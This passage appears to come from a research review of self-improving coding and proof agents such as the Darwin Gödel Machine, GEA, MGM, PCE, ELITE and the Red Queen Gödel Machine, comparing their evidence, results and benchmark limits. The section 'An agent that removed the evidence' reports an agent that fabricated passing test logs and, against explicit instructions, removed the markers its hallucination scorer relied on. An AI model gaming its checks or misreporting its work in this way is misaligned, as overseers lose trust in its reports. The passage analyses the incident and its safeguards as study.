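- A persistent memory, kept in a file, for conclusions and plans. One entry notes that agent 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, that agent 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine the two.
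- A warning when one answer dominates. This caught the reviewer that accepted 99% of papers, and accuracy rose from 49% to 63% after the correction.
- Advice that depends on the remaining budget, with fundamental changes early in the run and cautious ones near the end.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer to features like the tracker and the memory, but they infer this from reading the code. They transferred each meta agent as a whole and did not remove its features one at a time, so some features may do little. For example, the tracker's trend may not show whether any one branch is improving, because ten successive agents in an archive can belong to several branches. The features are all familiar engineering practices that Claude would know from its training data, so the search found that they were worth adding but did not invent them.

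### Whether improvement accelerates

Getting better at improving is necessary for self-improvement to accelerate, but it isn't sufficient. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, preprint, late September 2026) concludes that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones, but that the evidence does not establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. The central obstacles it names are the quality of feedback, interactions between updates, and the lack of independent validation.

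Whether hyperagents count as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines it by whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement, and hyperagents meet this definition. Under the stricter definition in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a system must help produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and such gains must continue across successive systems.

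The transfer experiment compares only two points in such a sequence, the original meta agent and an evolved one. Showing that the gains continue would require measuring imp@50 for meta agents from several stages of a run, say after 25, 50, 75 and 100 iterations, and finding that it rises at each stage. If most of the gain came from learning to read error reports, imp@50 would rise once and then level off.

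Resources were not held equal either, because Zhang and colleagues count iterations, and an evolved meta agent may make more model calls in each one. A run of 100 iterations on paper review and robotics used about 33 million tokens for self-modification and 51 million for testing. Without these figures for each meta agent in the transfer test, we can't tell how much of the higher imp@50 came from extra computation.

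A longer experiment tested more directly whether improvements compound. DGM-H ran for 200 iterations on maths grading, with the meta agent now able to keep modifying itself. It reached 0.640 (0.550–0.720) when started from transferred hyperagents and 0.610 (0.510–0.680) when started from the original hyperagent, a difference that was not significant. The transferred hyperagents had already reached 0.630 within 50 iterations with their meta agents fixed. Earlier experience therefore helped the search improve faster at first, but 150 more iterations of self-modification added almost nothing.

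Zhang and colleagues reply that gains get harder near the top of a scale, so going from 0.7 to 0.8 is a bigger achievement than going from 0.0 to 0.1. This is a good reason not to treat a flattening curve as proof that the meta agent has stopped improving, but it doesn't show that it is still improving. There was also some room left above 0.64, since ProofAutoGrader, a grading prompt carefully written by human researchers, scored 0.670 on the same test. When DGM-H started from that prompt with a transferred meta agent, it reached 0.700. On the full grading benchmark, which includes tasks from the search, accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601, mainly because the new grader recognised more partly correct and almost correct solutions.

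The revised paper reports that improvement levels off within a few hundred iterations, possibly because the tasks and the evaluator stay fixed. It describes self-accelerating improvement as a long-term motivation, not an established result.

Evidence from elsewhere is similarly modest. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review, found no controlled comparison in a physical system that isolates the benefit of improving the improver. The closest it found was the hyperagents' simulated robot task, where the fixed meta agent scored 0.213 and the editable one scored 0.372. The review also describes SpecRSI, which trains an improver on records of completed searches. Starting from the same program, the trained improver gained 6.9 percentage points, about a fifth more than the original improver's 5.7. This is one step of the kind that *From Grind to Grasp* requires. *Recursive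 self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) considers it unclear how well such loops can make frontier AI research more efficient.

*RSI-Env* (2026) describes a system that improved itself twice. The system first edited its scaffold, which raised its score on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, from 82% to 85%. The updated system then wrote 48 training examples and used them to train its own model, which raised the score to 88%. The two gains were equal, so the system kept improving but not at an increasing rate. It is unclear whether the new scaffold helped with the second step, since the original system might have gained the same three points by training its model.

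## What information guides each self-modification

An agent that edits itself needs evidence about what to change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), this evidence is the log of one failed attempt at one task, which a model turns into a request for a new feature. Among systems from 2026, Group-Evolving Agents, the Mendel Gödel Machine and population-centred evolution add evidence from other tasks or other agents, while ELITE uses no task results. Whether these alternatives work better than the single log depends partly on how much that log helped.

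### Whether the failed task steers the edit

Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, tested this with the DGM's released records. His test relies on the fact that the DGM draws the failed task at random from the tasks its parent failed. If the log steers the edit, the child should solve that task more often than the parent's other failures. For each child he computes

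d = Y(e) − the average of Y over the parent's other failures,

where e is the task whose log o1 read, and Y is 1 for a task the child solves and 0 for a task it fails. Suppose the parent failed 40 tasks, and the child solves e and 3 of the other 39. Then d = 1 − 3/39 = 0.92. If the child solves 3 of the others but not e, d is −0.08. An average near zero over many edits means that it made no difference which log o1 read.

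The records cover six runs: the full DGM, the version with a fixed editor and the version without an archive, each on SWE-bench and Polyglot. In 145 cases, the edit produced a working child that later attempted the task whose log o1 had read. Twelve of these children (8.3%) solved that task, compared with about 16 expected by chance. The children solved 11.6% of their parents' other failures, so the difference is −3.3 points, with a 95% interval from −8.2 to +2.0. The test had an 89% chance of detecting an 8-point advantage and a 72% chance of detecting a 6-point advantage, so it could have missed a smaller one. There was also no detectable advantage on other tasks in the same programming language or repository.

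The DGM's design may explain this, because o1 has to propose general improvements and the agent that writes the code sees only the proposal. Early in the SWE-bench run, o1 responded to three failures from two repositories with the same proposal, an editor that can change a range of lines. It might have proposed this after reading almost any log.

The logs can be useful even when d is zero. If a clumsy file editor causes most failures, fixing it helps the task in the log and the other tasks equally, so d is zero but the total score rises. In the full DGM's SWE-bench run, a typical edit repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6, and the average gain was 1.1 points.

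Rong He then simulated that run with edits whose average effect was zero, so that only selection could raise the best score. The best agent in the simulations reached a median of 51%, compared with 50% in the real run. Selection among undirected edits would therefore have been enough to produce the DGM's result. The simulation doesn't prove that this happened, because he took the spread of the edits' effects and the share of working children from the same run. The simulated results also varied widely, with 90% of them between 37% and 65%.

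On SWE-bench, the DGM sometimes replaces the failed task with a goal that its designers wrote, such as submitting fewer empty patches. All eight working children with this goal submitted fewer empty patches than their parents. But edits with a written goal raised the score by 0.34 points on average, almost the same as the 0.33 points for edits based on a failed task.

The records contain no sign that higher-scoring agents wrote edits that raised the score more, but these agents did keep producing working children. When agents edited themselves on SWE-bench, the share of working children rose from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second. With the fixed editor, it fell from 42% to 23%.

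In a separate experiment, a small model, Qwen3-4B, was given a question it had answered wrongly, along with the correct answer, and rewrote its own instructions. The new instructions fixed that question 52% of the time and the other failures 27% of the time, so feedback can steer an edit. But the total score fell by 19 points on average, because the rewrites broke 31% of the answers that had been correct. Many of the rewrites dropped or changed a line about the length and format of answers. Rewrites made without any evidence lowered the score by 35 points, though there were only three of them.

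Results improved when many failures shared a cause. After He planted faulty rules in the instructions, such as rounding arithmetic results to the nearest ten, rewrites based on one failure gained 5.4 points. In a follow-up with an agent that uses tools, a different failure from the same family of tasks helped the editor as much as the target failure did, while a failure from another family helped much less. Gains on new questions came mainly from settings where failures shared a cause.

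These experiments used models with about 4 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to how stronger models edit themselves. The DGM analysis covers one system, which tested each agent once and, in most of the Polyglot cases, used only ten tasks. Together, the experiments and the analysis suggest that an editor mainly needs to tell a common cause from an accident, which is hard to do from a single log.

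### Two parents that share their records

Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, a paper from February 2026, have pairs of agents learn from each other. Their system, GEA, ranks every agent in the archive by

score × √novelty.

Novelty measures how much the set of tasks an agent solves differs from the sets solved by the four agents most similar to it. An agent's rank depends on its score multiplied by the square root of its novelty. An agent with a score of 0.5 and a novelty of 0.16 gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so it ranks below an agent with a score of 0.4 and a novelty of 0.36, which gets 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

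The two highest-ranked agents become parents. For each one, GEA collects the edits that led to its present code, along with its patch, log and result on one task it failed. Then o1 reads both parents' records and writes separate instructions for each parent. Each parent edits a copy of itself, so every iteration produces two children. A useful tool from one branch of the family tree can thus reach another branch, which cannot happen in the DGM.

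The baseline was a version of the DGM in which a single parent sees only its own records. Both systems created 60 agents on SWE-bench and 40 on Polyglot, using Claude Haiku 4.5 at first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 later. Each run cost about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot.

On SWE-bench Verified, GEA's best agent scored 71.0% and the DGM's scored 56.7%, but these scores don't seem to come from the same set of tasks. A score of 71.0% corresponds to 355 of 500 tasks and is impossible with 60, while 56.7% corresponds to 34 of 60 and is impossible with 500. This makes the 14-point lead hard to interpret. On Polyglot, GEA's agent scored 88.3% and the DGM's scored 68.3%. Both scores fit a set of 60 tasks, of which GEA's agent solved 53 and the DGM's solved 41.

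The two searches also choose parents differently, so even the Polyglot result doesn't isolate the effect of sharing. The agents' code gives more direct evidence. Weng and colleagues identified nine important tool improvements, of which GEA's best agent had eight and the DGM's had five. The DGM had also discovered the other four, but in branches that did not lead to its best agent.

They also report that GEA's best agent drew on 17 earlier agents, compared with 9 for the DGM's. This is weaker evidence, because an agent with two sources of experience in every generation will accumulate more ancestors whether or not that experience helps.

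A robustness test compared how many iterations GEA and the DGM needed to repair a bug inserted into an agent's own code. GEA needed 1, 1, 2, 1 and 2 iterations in five trials, an average of 1.4. The DGM needed 5, 4, 5, 6 and 5, an average of 5. But in GEA's trials, the faulty agent's partner was a bug-free agent from its original parent group. The test therefore shows that records from a closely related working agent speed up a repair. It doesn't show whether sharing records helps with a fault that every agent has, which is probably the more important question for progress beyond the current best agent.

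### Comparisons across tasks and lineages

The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM), from August 2026, chooses parents by clade as HGM does, but it has three ways of creating a child:

- **Clonal mutation** uses one failed attempt, as in the DGM and HGM.
- **Reaction-norm mutation** uses the same agent's attempts at two tasks, at least one of them a failure. The editor looks for a pattern that connects them. In biology, a reaction norm describes how the same genes produce different traits in different environments.
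- **Cross-lineage hybridization** uses attempts by two agents from different lineages at the same task. If only one agent succeeded, the other one gets the edit. If both failed, the agent with the better record gets it.

In hybridization, the agent that receives the edit works out from the other agent's log what to do differently and writes its own version instead of copying the other's code. For each child, MGM picks an operation at random, with fixed weights, from those for which it has suitable logs. When choosing an agent's next test, MGM favours tasks that some agent has already failed, which makes it more likely that two lineages have attempted the same task.

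Comparing failures can narrow down their cause. Suppose, as a simplification, that an agent consists of features that are either right or wrong. One task needs features 1, 2, 3 and 4, another needs 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the agent fails both. Based on the first failure alone, any of four features could be wrong. If a single wrong feature caused both failures, it must be 3 or 4, so a random guess is right half the time instead of a quarter.

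If features 1 and 5 are the wrong ones, though, the comparison points to two features that work. *Mendel Gödel Machine* proves that comparative edits are more likely to hit a real fault, but the proof assumes that the comparison is sound, which excludes this case. Its simulations also take the advantage as an input, and when it is set to zero, MGM performs like HGM. Only experiments with real agents can show that the comparisons are usually sound.

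MGM had the same starting agent and budget (24 edits and 200 tests) as the HGM run with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On the SWE-bench Verified subset, it reached 78.3%, a lead of three tasks out of 60 over HGM. On Polyglot the lead was much larger. The ablations, which remove one operation at a time, used the Polyglot subset, where the percentages correspond to these numbers of tasks out of 59:

| Version | Score | Tasks solved |
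|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 50.8% | 30 |
| HGM | 77.9% | 46 |
| MGM | 93.2% | 55 |
| MGM without reaction-norm mutation | 79.7% | 47 |
| MGM without hybridization | 74.6% | 44 |

MGM outperforms HGM, which has neither of MGM's two comparative operations, but with only one of them MGM does about as well as HGM. The operations may reinforce each other, perhaps because hybridization spreads improvements that reaction-norm mutation finds. The full version may also have had a lucky run, since the paper acknowledges that cost limited the number of repeated searches. The ablations keep MGM's change to how test tasks are chosen, so they don't show what that change contributes.

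MGM's gains carried over to other benchmarks better than HGM's. On the SWE-bench Pro subset, where HGM's agent had fallen below the starting agent, the agent that MGM evolved on Polyglot scored 26.7%, a gain of 10 points. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, MGM's agent scored 55.0%, HGM's 43.3% and the starting agent 41.7%. Because MGM reuses existing logs, the extra evidence added little running time. Its runs took 96 and 40 hours on eight H100 processors, compared with 93 and 44 hours for HGM.

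### Evidence from the whole population

GEA and MGM still show the editor only two sets of records at a time. *The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses records from every agent that has attempted a task.

They start from a GEA run on SWE-bench in which the evolved agents together solved 9 more of the 60 tasks than the best agent did. This may mean that useful abilities stay scattered across the archive, but randomness explains part of the gap. When they tested the best agent from a GEA run on Polyglot five times, it solved 92% of the tasks on average, but it solved every task at least once. Even identical agents would therefore solve more tasks together than any one of them does in a single test.

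Population-centred evolution (PCE) adds a step before the usual diagnosis. For the selected task, a program counts the outcomes of all recorded attempts. A second agent then reads a selection of the logs, patches and earlier edits, writes an observation of at most 60 words, and may also name up to three files that could be responsible. The diagnosing model receives this "population block" together with the records of two parents, and checks whether the observation applies to the parent's code.

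In one example, 17 agents had attempted a Django task. Six solved it, ten submitted an empty patch and one changed only tests. Earlier agents had tried allowing more retries, but the logs showed that this did not reliably prevent empty patches. The parent's code could end an attempt without checking whether a patch existed, so the modification added this check and a limited number of repair attempts to the child. With only one log, the natural conclusion would have been that the agent misunderstood the task.

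Yan and colleagues compared PCE with GEA using the same DeepSeek models, starting agent, selection rule and diagnosis prompt, and each run produced 20 children. This comparison is better controlled than GEA's own comparison with the DGM. They ran each system twice on SWE-bench and three times on Polyglot. On the tasks that guided the search, PCE's best agents averaged 75.0% on SWE-bench and 99.4% on Polyglot, while GEA's averaged 70.0% and 85.6%. Every PCE run beat every GEA run on the same benchmark.

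The lead shrinks in later tests. In the main Polyglot run, PCE's best agent scored 100% during the search and GEA's 90%, but over five new tests on the same tasks they averaged 96% and 92%. These are the results on tasks that played no part in the search:

| Tasks | Starting agent | GEA | PCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 from SWE-bench Verified | 70 solved | 98 solved | 102 solved |
| 60 others from SWE-bench Verified, average of five tests | 53.3% | 65.3% | 70.3% |
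| 165 from Polyglot | 103 solved | 149 solved | 160 solved |

The four-task lead in the first row could easily be chance. The evidence that abilities spread between agents is also stronger on Polyglot. Yan and colleagues measured how often a child solved a task that both of its parents had failed but some earlier agent had solved. On Polyglot, the rate was 73% for PCE and 45% for GEA. On SWE-bench, it was 36% and 33%, and the two systems' individual runs overlapped.

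Ablations on Polyglot test the extra evidence separately from the extra analysis step. GEA's best agent in the main run solved 54 of 60 tasks. Adding the analysis step with only the parents' records gave 55, and adding it with separate summaries of every agent's attempt gave 56. Giving the diagnosing model only the outcome counts gave 59, and the full block gave 60. Knowing how often each kind of outcome occurred seems more useful than reading about many individual attempts. But each ablation was a single search, and the best agents from the three GEA runs solved between 49 and 54 tasks, so differences of a few tasks are weak evidence.

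In a smaller test, Yan and colleagues generated five proposals for each of three situations from a GEA run, with and without a population block. The block raised the number of proposals that changed the agent's control logic, as opposed to its instructions or tools, from two to five in one situation and from zero to two in another. In the third, the number stayed at zero. Where they tested adding raw logs instead, none of the proposals changed the control logic. Evidence from other agents can therefore change what the editor proposes, but the effect depends on the form of the evidence.

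PCE also used fewer tokens than GEA, with 1.92 billion compared with 2.98 billion on SWE-bench, and 0.41 billion compared with 0.99 billion on Polyglot. The additional analysis used tokens, but the evolved agents needed much shorter attempts to finish their tasks, which saved far more.

### Combining edits without task scores

ELITE removes task results from the search altogether. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, a paper from November 2026, built it so that the editor sees only source code and a history of earlier edits. Each generation works as follows:

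1. A model reads the current agent's code and proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a specific limitation.
2. It implements each proposal separately on a copy of the same parent.
3. Automatic checks remove children that don't run, lack a required interface or change files they shouldn't.
4. The model compares the remaining children. It judges which changes complement each other, which overlap or conflict, and which are incomplete or too complicated.
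5. It writes one new agent that contains a compatible selection of the changes.
6. The new agent replaces the parent if it passes stricter checks, including a short trial of its tools and main loop. Otherwise the parent stays.

In one case, the first child had a shell tool that reported whether a command had failed, and the second had a shell tool that could read very long output. The combined agent could do both, whereas keeping only the better child would have lost one of these improvements.

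Ren and colleagues ran ELITE, the DGM and HGM three times each with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The DGM and HGM used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to guide their searches, and ELITE used none. The table gives average scores, including those on two benchmarks that played no part in any of the searches:

| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Tests during search | Tokens | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
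| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – | – |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | 2.9 billion | 43.2 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | 2.1 billion | 15.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | 80 million | 4.9 |

ELITE came within 3 points of HGM on the tasks that had guided HGM's search. On the other two benchmarks, every ELITE run scored higher than every run of the DGM and HGM. The estimated costs were $8 for ELITE, $30 for HGM and $45 for the DGM. With another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE was further behind on SWE-bench Pro, scoring 45.6% to the DGM's 50.0%, but it again led on the other benchmarks. The DGM and HGM had only one run each with that model.

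To see what scores would add, Ren and colleagues kept the seven children but tested each on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks and continued from the best. This version reached 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, 6 points above ELITE, but scored 70.0% on Verified and 62.0% on Polyglot, 3 and 7 points below ELITE. Scores thus helped most on the benchmark they came from. However, this version was run only once, so its lower results elsewhere may not be typical.

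The starting agent may have made the problem easy. In the run analysed in detail, the first accepted agent already scored 81.7%, a gain of 21.7 points out of the run's total of 26.7. Six of the seven children in that generation scored between 76.7% and 83.3%. Almost any sensible edit seems to have removed the same large weakness, so scores would have been little help in choosing between those edits. The seventh child scored 3.3%, but the combined agent avoided whatever was wrong with it.

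Another run started from mini-swe-agent, an established coding agent, using Claude Opus 5.5. The agent's score rose from 71.7% to 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro and by 6 to 8 points on the other two benchmarks. ELITE can therefore also improve an agent that has no obvious handicap, although this was again a single run.

ELITE still depends on some testing, in the form of automatic checks. Without them, its agents averaged 59.4%, 51.3% and 45.3% on the three benchmarks, below the starting agent on all of them. The checks establish only that an agent runs, so improving it depends on the model's knowledge of good software. Two of the five accepted updates in the analysed run lowered the score, and ELITE could not detect this. It also keeps no archive, so it could not have gone back to an earlier agent.

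### How far the studies agree

The studies used different models, budgets and tasks, which rules out a ranking of the systems:

| System | What the editor sees | Models | Size of a run | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEA | Records of two parents | Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, o1 for diagnosis | 40 or 60 agents | DGM |
| MGM | One attempt, or two for comparison | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 24 edits, 200 tests | HGM |
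| PCE | Records of two parents and a summary of all attempts at one task | DeepSeek-V4-Flash or V4.1-Flash, V4-Pro for diagnosis | 20 agents | GEA |
| ELITE | Source code and past edits | DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Qwen-3.7-Plus | 10 generations, no task tests | DGM and HGM |

On SWE-bench Pro, MGM's starting agent scored 16.7% and ELITE's scored 60.0% with DeepSeek. This gap is larger than any improvement either paper reports on that benchmark.

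There is reasonable agreement that a single failure log is a weak guide. In the DGM, the choice of log made no detectable difference, and ELITE made comparable progress without reading any logs. The experiments with planted faults don't contradict this, because the editor saw the correct answer and the fault was in a text only a few lines long. A log is most useful when it exposes a cause of failure that the editor can change and that affects many tasks.

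Results from GEA, MGM and PCE all support sharing, but much more clearly on Polyglot than on SWE-bench. PCE's results also suggest that a short account of what happened across the population helps the editor more than additional raw logs do. ELITE shares differently, by combining changes from several children of one parent. No study compares this approach with using evidence from an archive, or uses both.

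The studies disagree most about the effects of using scores. In ELITE's experiments with DeepSeek, searches guided by scores improved performance on the benchmark they were tested on and almost nothing else. But MGM and PCE also select by score, and their agents improved on tasks outside the search, so selection by score doesn't have to produce narrow improvements. The simulation of the DGM suggests that selection may even account for most of the improvement when the edits have no clear direction. GEA and PCE also draw the failed task at random, so Rong He's test could show whether shared evidence gives their edits more direction than the DGM's had.

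## The test as a limit: gamed scores and changing benchmarks

A search that selects agents by score may favour one because it is good at the tasks, because it was lucky, or because its code exploits a fault in the test. The score alone doesn't distinguish between these causes. Luck tends to disappear on a retest. But an exploit is part of the agent's code, so it keeps working as long as the test has the same fault, and the agent's children inherit it.

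### How much luck can add

Suppose a search produces 40 equally good agents, each with a 50% chance of solving any task. On 60 tasks, each solves 30 on average, with a standard deviation of √(60 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 3.9. The best of 40 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the best agent solves about 30 + 2.16 × 3.9 ≈ 38 tasks, or 64%. If the starting agent scored 50%, the search seems to have gained 14 points, even though its edits made no difference.

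The best score would average 60% with 10 agents and 66% with 100. Using more tasks makes the best score less inflated. The best of 40 agents on 600 tasks would average 54%.

Chance affects scores less on real benchmarks, because an agent solves some tasks every time and others never. If each agent always solves 20 of the 60 tasks, never solves another 20, and has a 50% chance on each of the remaining 20, the standard deviation falls to 2.2 tasks and the best score among 40 agents averages 58%.

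Testing the winner on new tasks removes the excess, since its expected score there is 50% again. Repeating the same 60 tasks removes the luck of one attempt, but it can't show whether the search has fitted the agent to those tasks. Noise also misdirects the search. If an agent scores well by luck and the system never retests it, that score stays in the archive, and the system keeps editing that agent when it should be editing a better one.

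### An agent that removed the evidence

The developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) found an exploit when they tried to use the search to fix a fault in their agents. The fault, according to Sakana AI, was that agents sometimes claimed to have used a tool they had never run. One agent wrote a false log of its unit tests running and passing. The log then became part of the agent's input, and the agent went on as if its changes had been tested.

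The developers wanted to know whether self-modification could stop these hallucinations. They wrote a scoring function that used markers in the agent's records to tell real tool use from invented. Many of the resulting edits were good solutions, but in some cases an agent removed the markers despite explicit instructions not to. The function then detected no hallucinations and reported a success.

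The developers noticed because the system records every change, so they could trace the high score to the edit behind it. A person can read the edits behind one suspicious score, but this becomes harder as a search produces more agents and longer patches.

The agent could game the scoring function in this way only because the function depended on something the agent could edit. In the DGM's main experiments, the benchmark's hidden tests are outside the agent's repository, so this trick would not have worked, though hidden tests can have other faults.

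### SWE-bench Verified after the audit

Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified for the DGM to avoid wasting computation on unsolvable tasks, and described all its tasks as solvable. OpenAI, which had released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, published an audit on 23 February 2026 and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

OpenAI gave two reasons. Frontier models had seen some of the problems during training, so they could reproduce a fix from memory. The audit also found that, of 138 tasks that models often failed, at least 82 (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions. Those 82 are about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

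An evolved agent uses the same model weights as its starting agent, so memorised fixes alone cannot explain why its score rose. But a better scaffold may help the model reach the file where it can apply a fix it remembers, and that gain might not carry over to unfamiliar software. The DGM's agent also improved on Polyglot, which is some evidence that it learned more than how to reach places where it could apply remembered fixes.

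Faulty tests matter most near the top of the scale. If the tests for 16% of the tasks reject correct work, an agent that solves everything else scores about 84%. It can only score higher by matching details that the tests require but the task description doesn't mention. A search would select for this as readily as for better programming. The DGM's score of 50% leaves room for real improvement, but small differences between agents with high scores are hard to interpret.

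### Whether a fixed test allows open-ended search

Even a flawless benchmark stops guiding the search once several agents solve every task, because their scores no longer show which of them to build on. The DGM's selection rule excludes agents with perfect scores, so it would return to weaker ones. One recent search has already reached 100% on its 60 Polyglot tasks.

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness without reference to scores, so a fixed test doesn't by itself rule it out. But once a system solves the test, selection doesn't favour instructive designs over pointless ones. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang observe that systems like the DGM depend on external benchmarks and human-designed criteria to keep improving.

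One response is to change the test as the agents improve. But if one agent scores 60% on one test and another scores 50% on a different test, the scores don't show which agent is better. Two systems from 2026 deal with this problem in different ways.

### Replacing the evaluator in stages

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, by Alex Iacob and colleagues, describes a search that improves evaluators along with the agents they judge. "Red Queen" refers to a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. The system (RQGM) combines hyperagents with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's clade-based selection. Each member of its archive is a repository that contains a meta agent, one or more task agents and one or more evaluators. For example, a task agent writes papers and an evaluator reviews them.

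The search proceeds in epochs:

1. One evaluator stays fixed for the whole epoch and scores every task agent.
2. The search meanwhile produces new evaluators and scores them on an "anchor", a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that a conference accepted or rejected.
3. At a checkpoint, the evaluator with the best record on the anchor takes over. The old one stays if there is a tie.
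4. If the evaluator changes, the system deletes all scores that depended on the old one. It keeps the agents and what they produced.

Deleting old scores keeps them from distorting the new ranking. Suppose a lenient reviewer accepted 40 of a writer's 50 papers, and its stricter successor accepts 3 of the next 10. Without deletion, the writer's record is 43 out of 60, or 72%. With deletion, it is 3 out of 10, or 30%, which is the relevant figure for the new epoch. When Iacob and colleagues turned deletion off, the ranking of the agents hardly changed after a replacement.

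Checkpoints come at powers of two, so the intervals between them keep doubling. Replacing the test at a checkpoint can invalidate every score so far, but the invalidated scores add up to less than twice the total budget, because 1 + 2 + 4 + … up to that budget is less than twice its size.

The system can also make an evaluator's weakness part of its next test. After a reviewer loses its place, the generated papers that it accepted form a pool, and later reviewers get credit for rejecting them. Their score becomes

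Q = ½ p₊ + ¼ p₋ + ¼ r,

where p₊ is the share of good anchor papers that the reviewer accepts, p₋ is the share of bad ones that it rejects, and r is the share of the pool that it rejects. A reviewer with 80%, 90% and 40% scores 0.725. One with 70%, 90% and 80% scores 0.775 and wins, although it is less accurate on the anchor.

#### Papers and proofs

No benchmark can grade a newly written paper, so the writer depends entirely on its reviewer. By the end of a run with a fixed reviewer, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers. Half of the papers in the anchor were rejected by their conference, so the reviewer had almost certainly become too lenient, and it could no longer guide the search.

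To compare writers, Iacob and colleagues had each produce 100 papers and gave them to four automated reviewers. The baseline was the same kind of search with a fixed evaluator. The table shows how many papers each reviewer accepted:

| Writer | Hand-made reviewer | Hyperagents reviewer | Baseline's reviewer | RQGM's reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 12 | 64 | 10 |
| RQGM, similar search cost | 2 | 43 | 81 | 29 |
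| RQGM, best in the full run | 5 | 40 | 86 | 31 |

The RQGM's writers did better with every reviewer, including the three that had not evolved alongside them. But the reviewers disagreed widely about the same papers, accepting between 5 and 86 of the best writer's. So the writers became more persuasive to automated reviewers, but no human expert judged whether the papers were better.

The baseline's reviewer accepted 45% of human-written test papers and 64% to 86% of the generated ones. The RQGM's reviewer accepted 32% of the human papers and about 30% of the papers generated by the RQGM's writers. Iacob and colleagues describe it as equally stringent on both. But equal acceptance rates are fair only if the papers are equally good, and the pool rewarded this reviewer for rejecting generated papers whatever their quality. It was also less accurate on human papers, at 80% compared with the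 baseline's 88%.

The proof-writing experiment gives a clearer view of how an agent and its evaluator can drift together. Three graders marked each prover's solutions to 20 Olympiad problems. These are the numbers of proofs that received full marks:

| Prover | Hand-made grader | Baseline's grader | RQGM's grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built prover | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Baseline | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| RQGM, all-round agent | 9 | 9 | 9 |
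| RQGM, best at proofs | 8 | 9 | 12 |

The graders gave identical totals for three of the provers. For the fourth, the grader from the same RQGM search as the prover gave full marks to 12 proofs, while the other two graders gave them to 8 and 9. The prover may have learned to satisfy that grader, or the grader may have recognised correct proofs that the others missed. With only 20 problems, the difference could also be due to chance. This prover had the highest average mark, 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for the hand-built prover and 3.73 for the baseline. Excluding marks from the RQGM's own grader, it averaged 4.03, slightly below the hand-built prover's 4.08 but still above the baseline's 3.60.

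#### Programming and robots

In programming, the RQGM used a code reviewer in addition to ordinary tests. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, its agent solved 23 of the 28 tasks held back from the search (82.1%), and the baseline's agent solved 21 (75.0%). On Polyglot, the RQGM's agent solved 119 of 166 tasks and the baseline's solved 116. These leads are small and each method had only one run per benchmark, so they are not good evidence that the evolving reviewer led to better programming agents. The RQGM used fewer tokens than the baseline to find its Polyglot agent, but more to find its DeepSWE agent.

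In a robot experiment, each method had five searches on the hyperagents' reward-design task, which used walking during the search and jumping in the final test. The evaluator used the same kind of formula throughout, but the walking task changed from open ground to obstacles of increasing width. All five searches with changing obstacles produced a jumping robot, compared with three of five on the original task, and the average height rose from 0.306 to 0.365 metres. Five searches is a small sample, but this is the best-replicated evidence in the paper that changing a test during the search can help.

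The anchor limits what better evaluators can achieve. If scores on the anchor are exact, every new evaluator scores higher on it than the one it replaces. If each estimate may be wrong by up to η, the new evaluator can score lower than the old one by at most 2η. Both results concern agreement with the anchor, which can itself contain errors. The RQGM therefore still has a fixed test, but applies it to the evaluators. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that progress beyond the anchor must come from additional objectives, such as the pool of wrongly accepted papers.

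### Harder problems with a fixed proof checker

In mathematics, one can change the problems without changing what counts as a solution. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, evolved agents that write proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks every step of a proof. The agents could rewrite their prompts, tools and workflow, but could not change the proof checker or the rest of the evaluation.

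The evaluation ignores an agent's own claims of success. It checks the returned proof against the original theorem, so an agent can't pass by proving an easier theorem. It rejects proofs that use Lean's placeholders for missing steps. It runs the agent's code in a separate process on a copy of the files, and reverts or rejects any change to protected files. The marker trick from the DGM experiment would not work here, because the records an agent writes don't affect whether its proof is valid.

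The search used 76 problems at a time, drawn from a pool of 365 at three levels: simple exercises, competition problems and problems from the Putnam, a university-level contest. After each generation, the benchmark changed as follows:

- If the best agent had solved more than 30% of the problems, the system retired up to six that every agent of that generation had solved.
- If the best agent had solved at least 70% of the problems at a retired problem's level, the replacement came from the next level. Otherwise it came from the same level.
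- The best agent then attempted the new set, and the change in its score served to measure the change in difficulty.

For the last step, the system keeps a coefficient c, which starts at 1. If the best agent scored 40% on the old set and 32% on the new one, the system multiplies c by 40/32 = 1.25. An agent that solves 36% of the new set then gets an adjusted score of 0.36 × 1.25 = 0.45, so it ranks above the earlier best agent.

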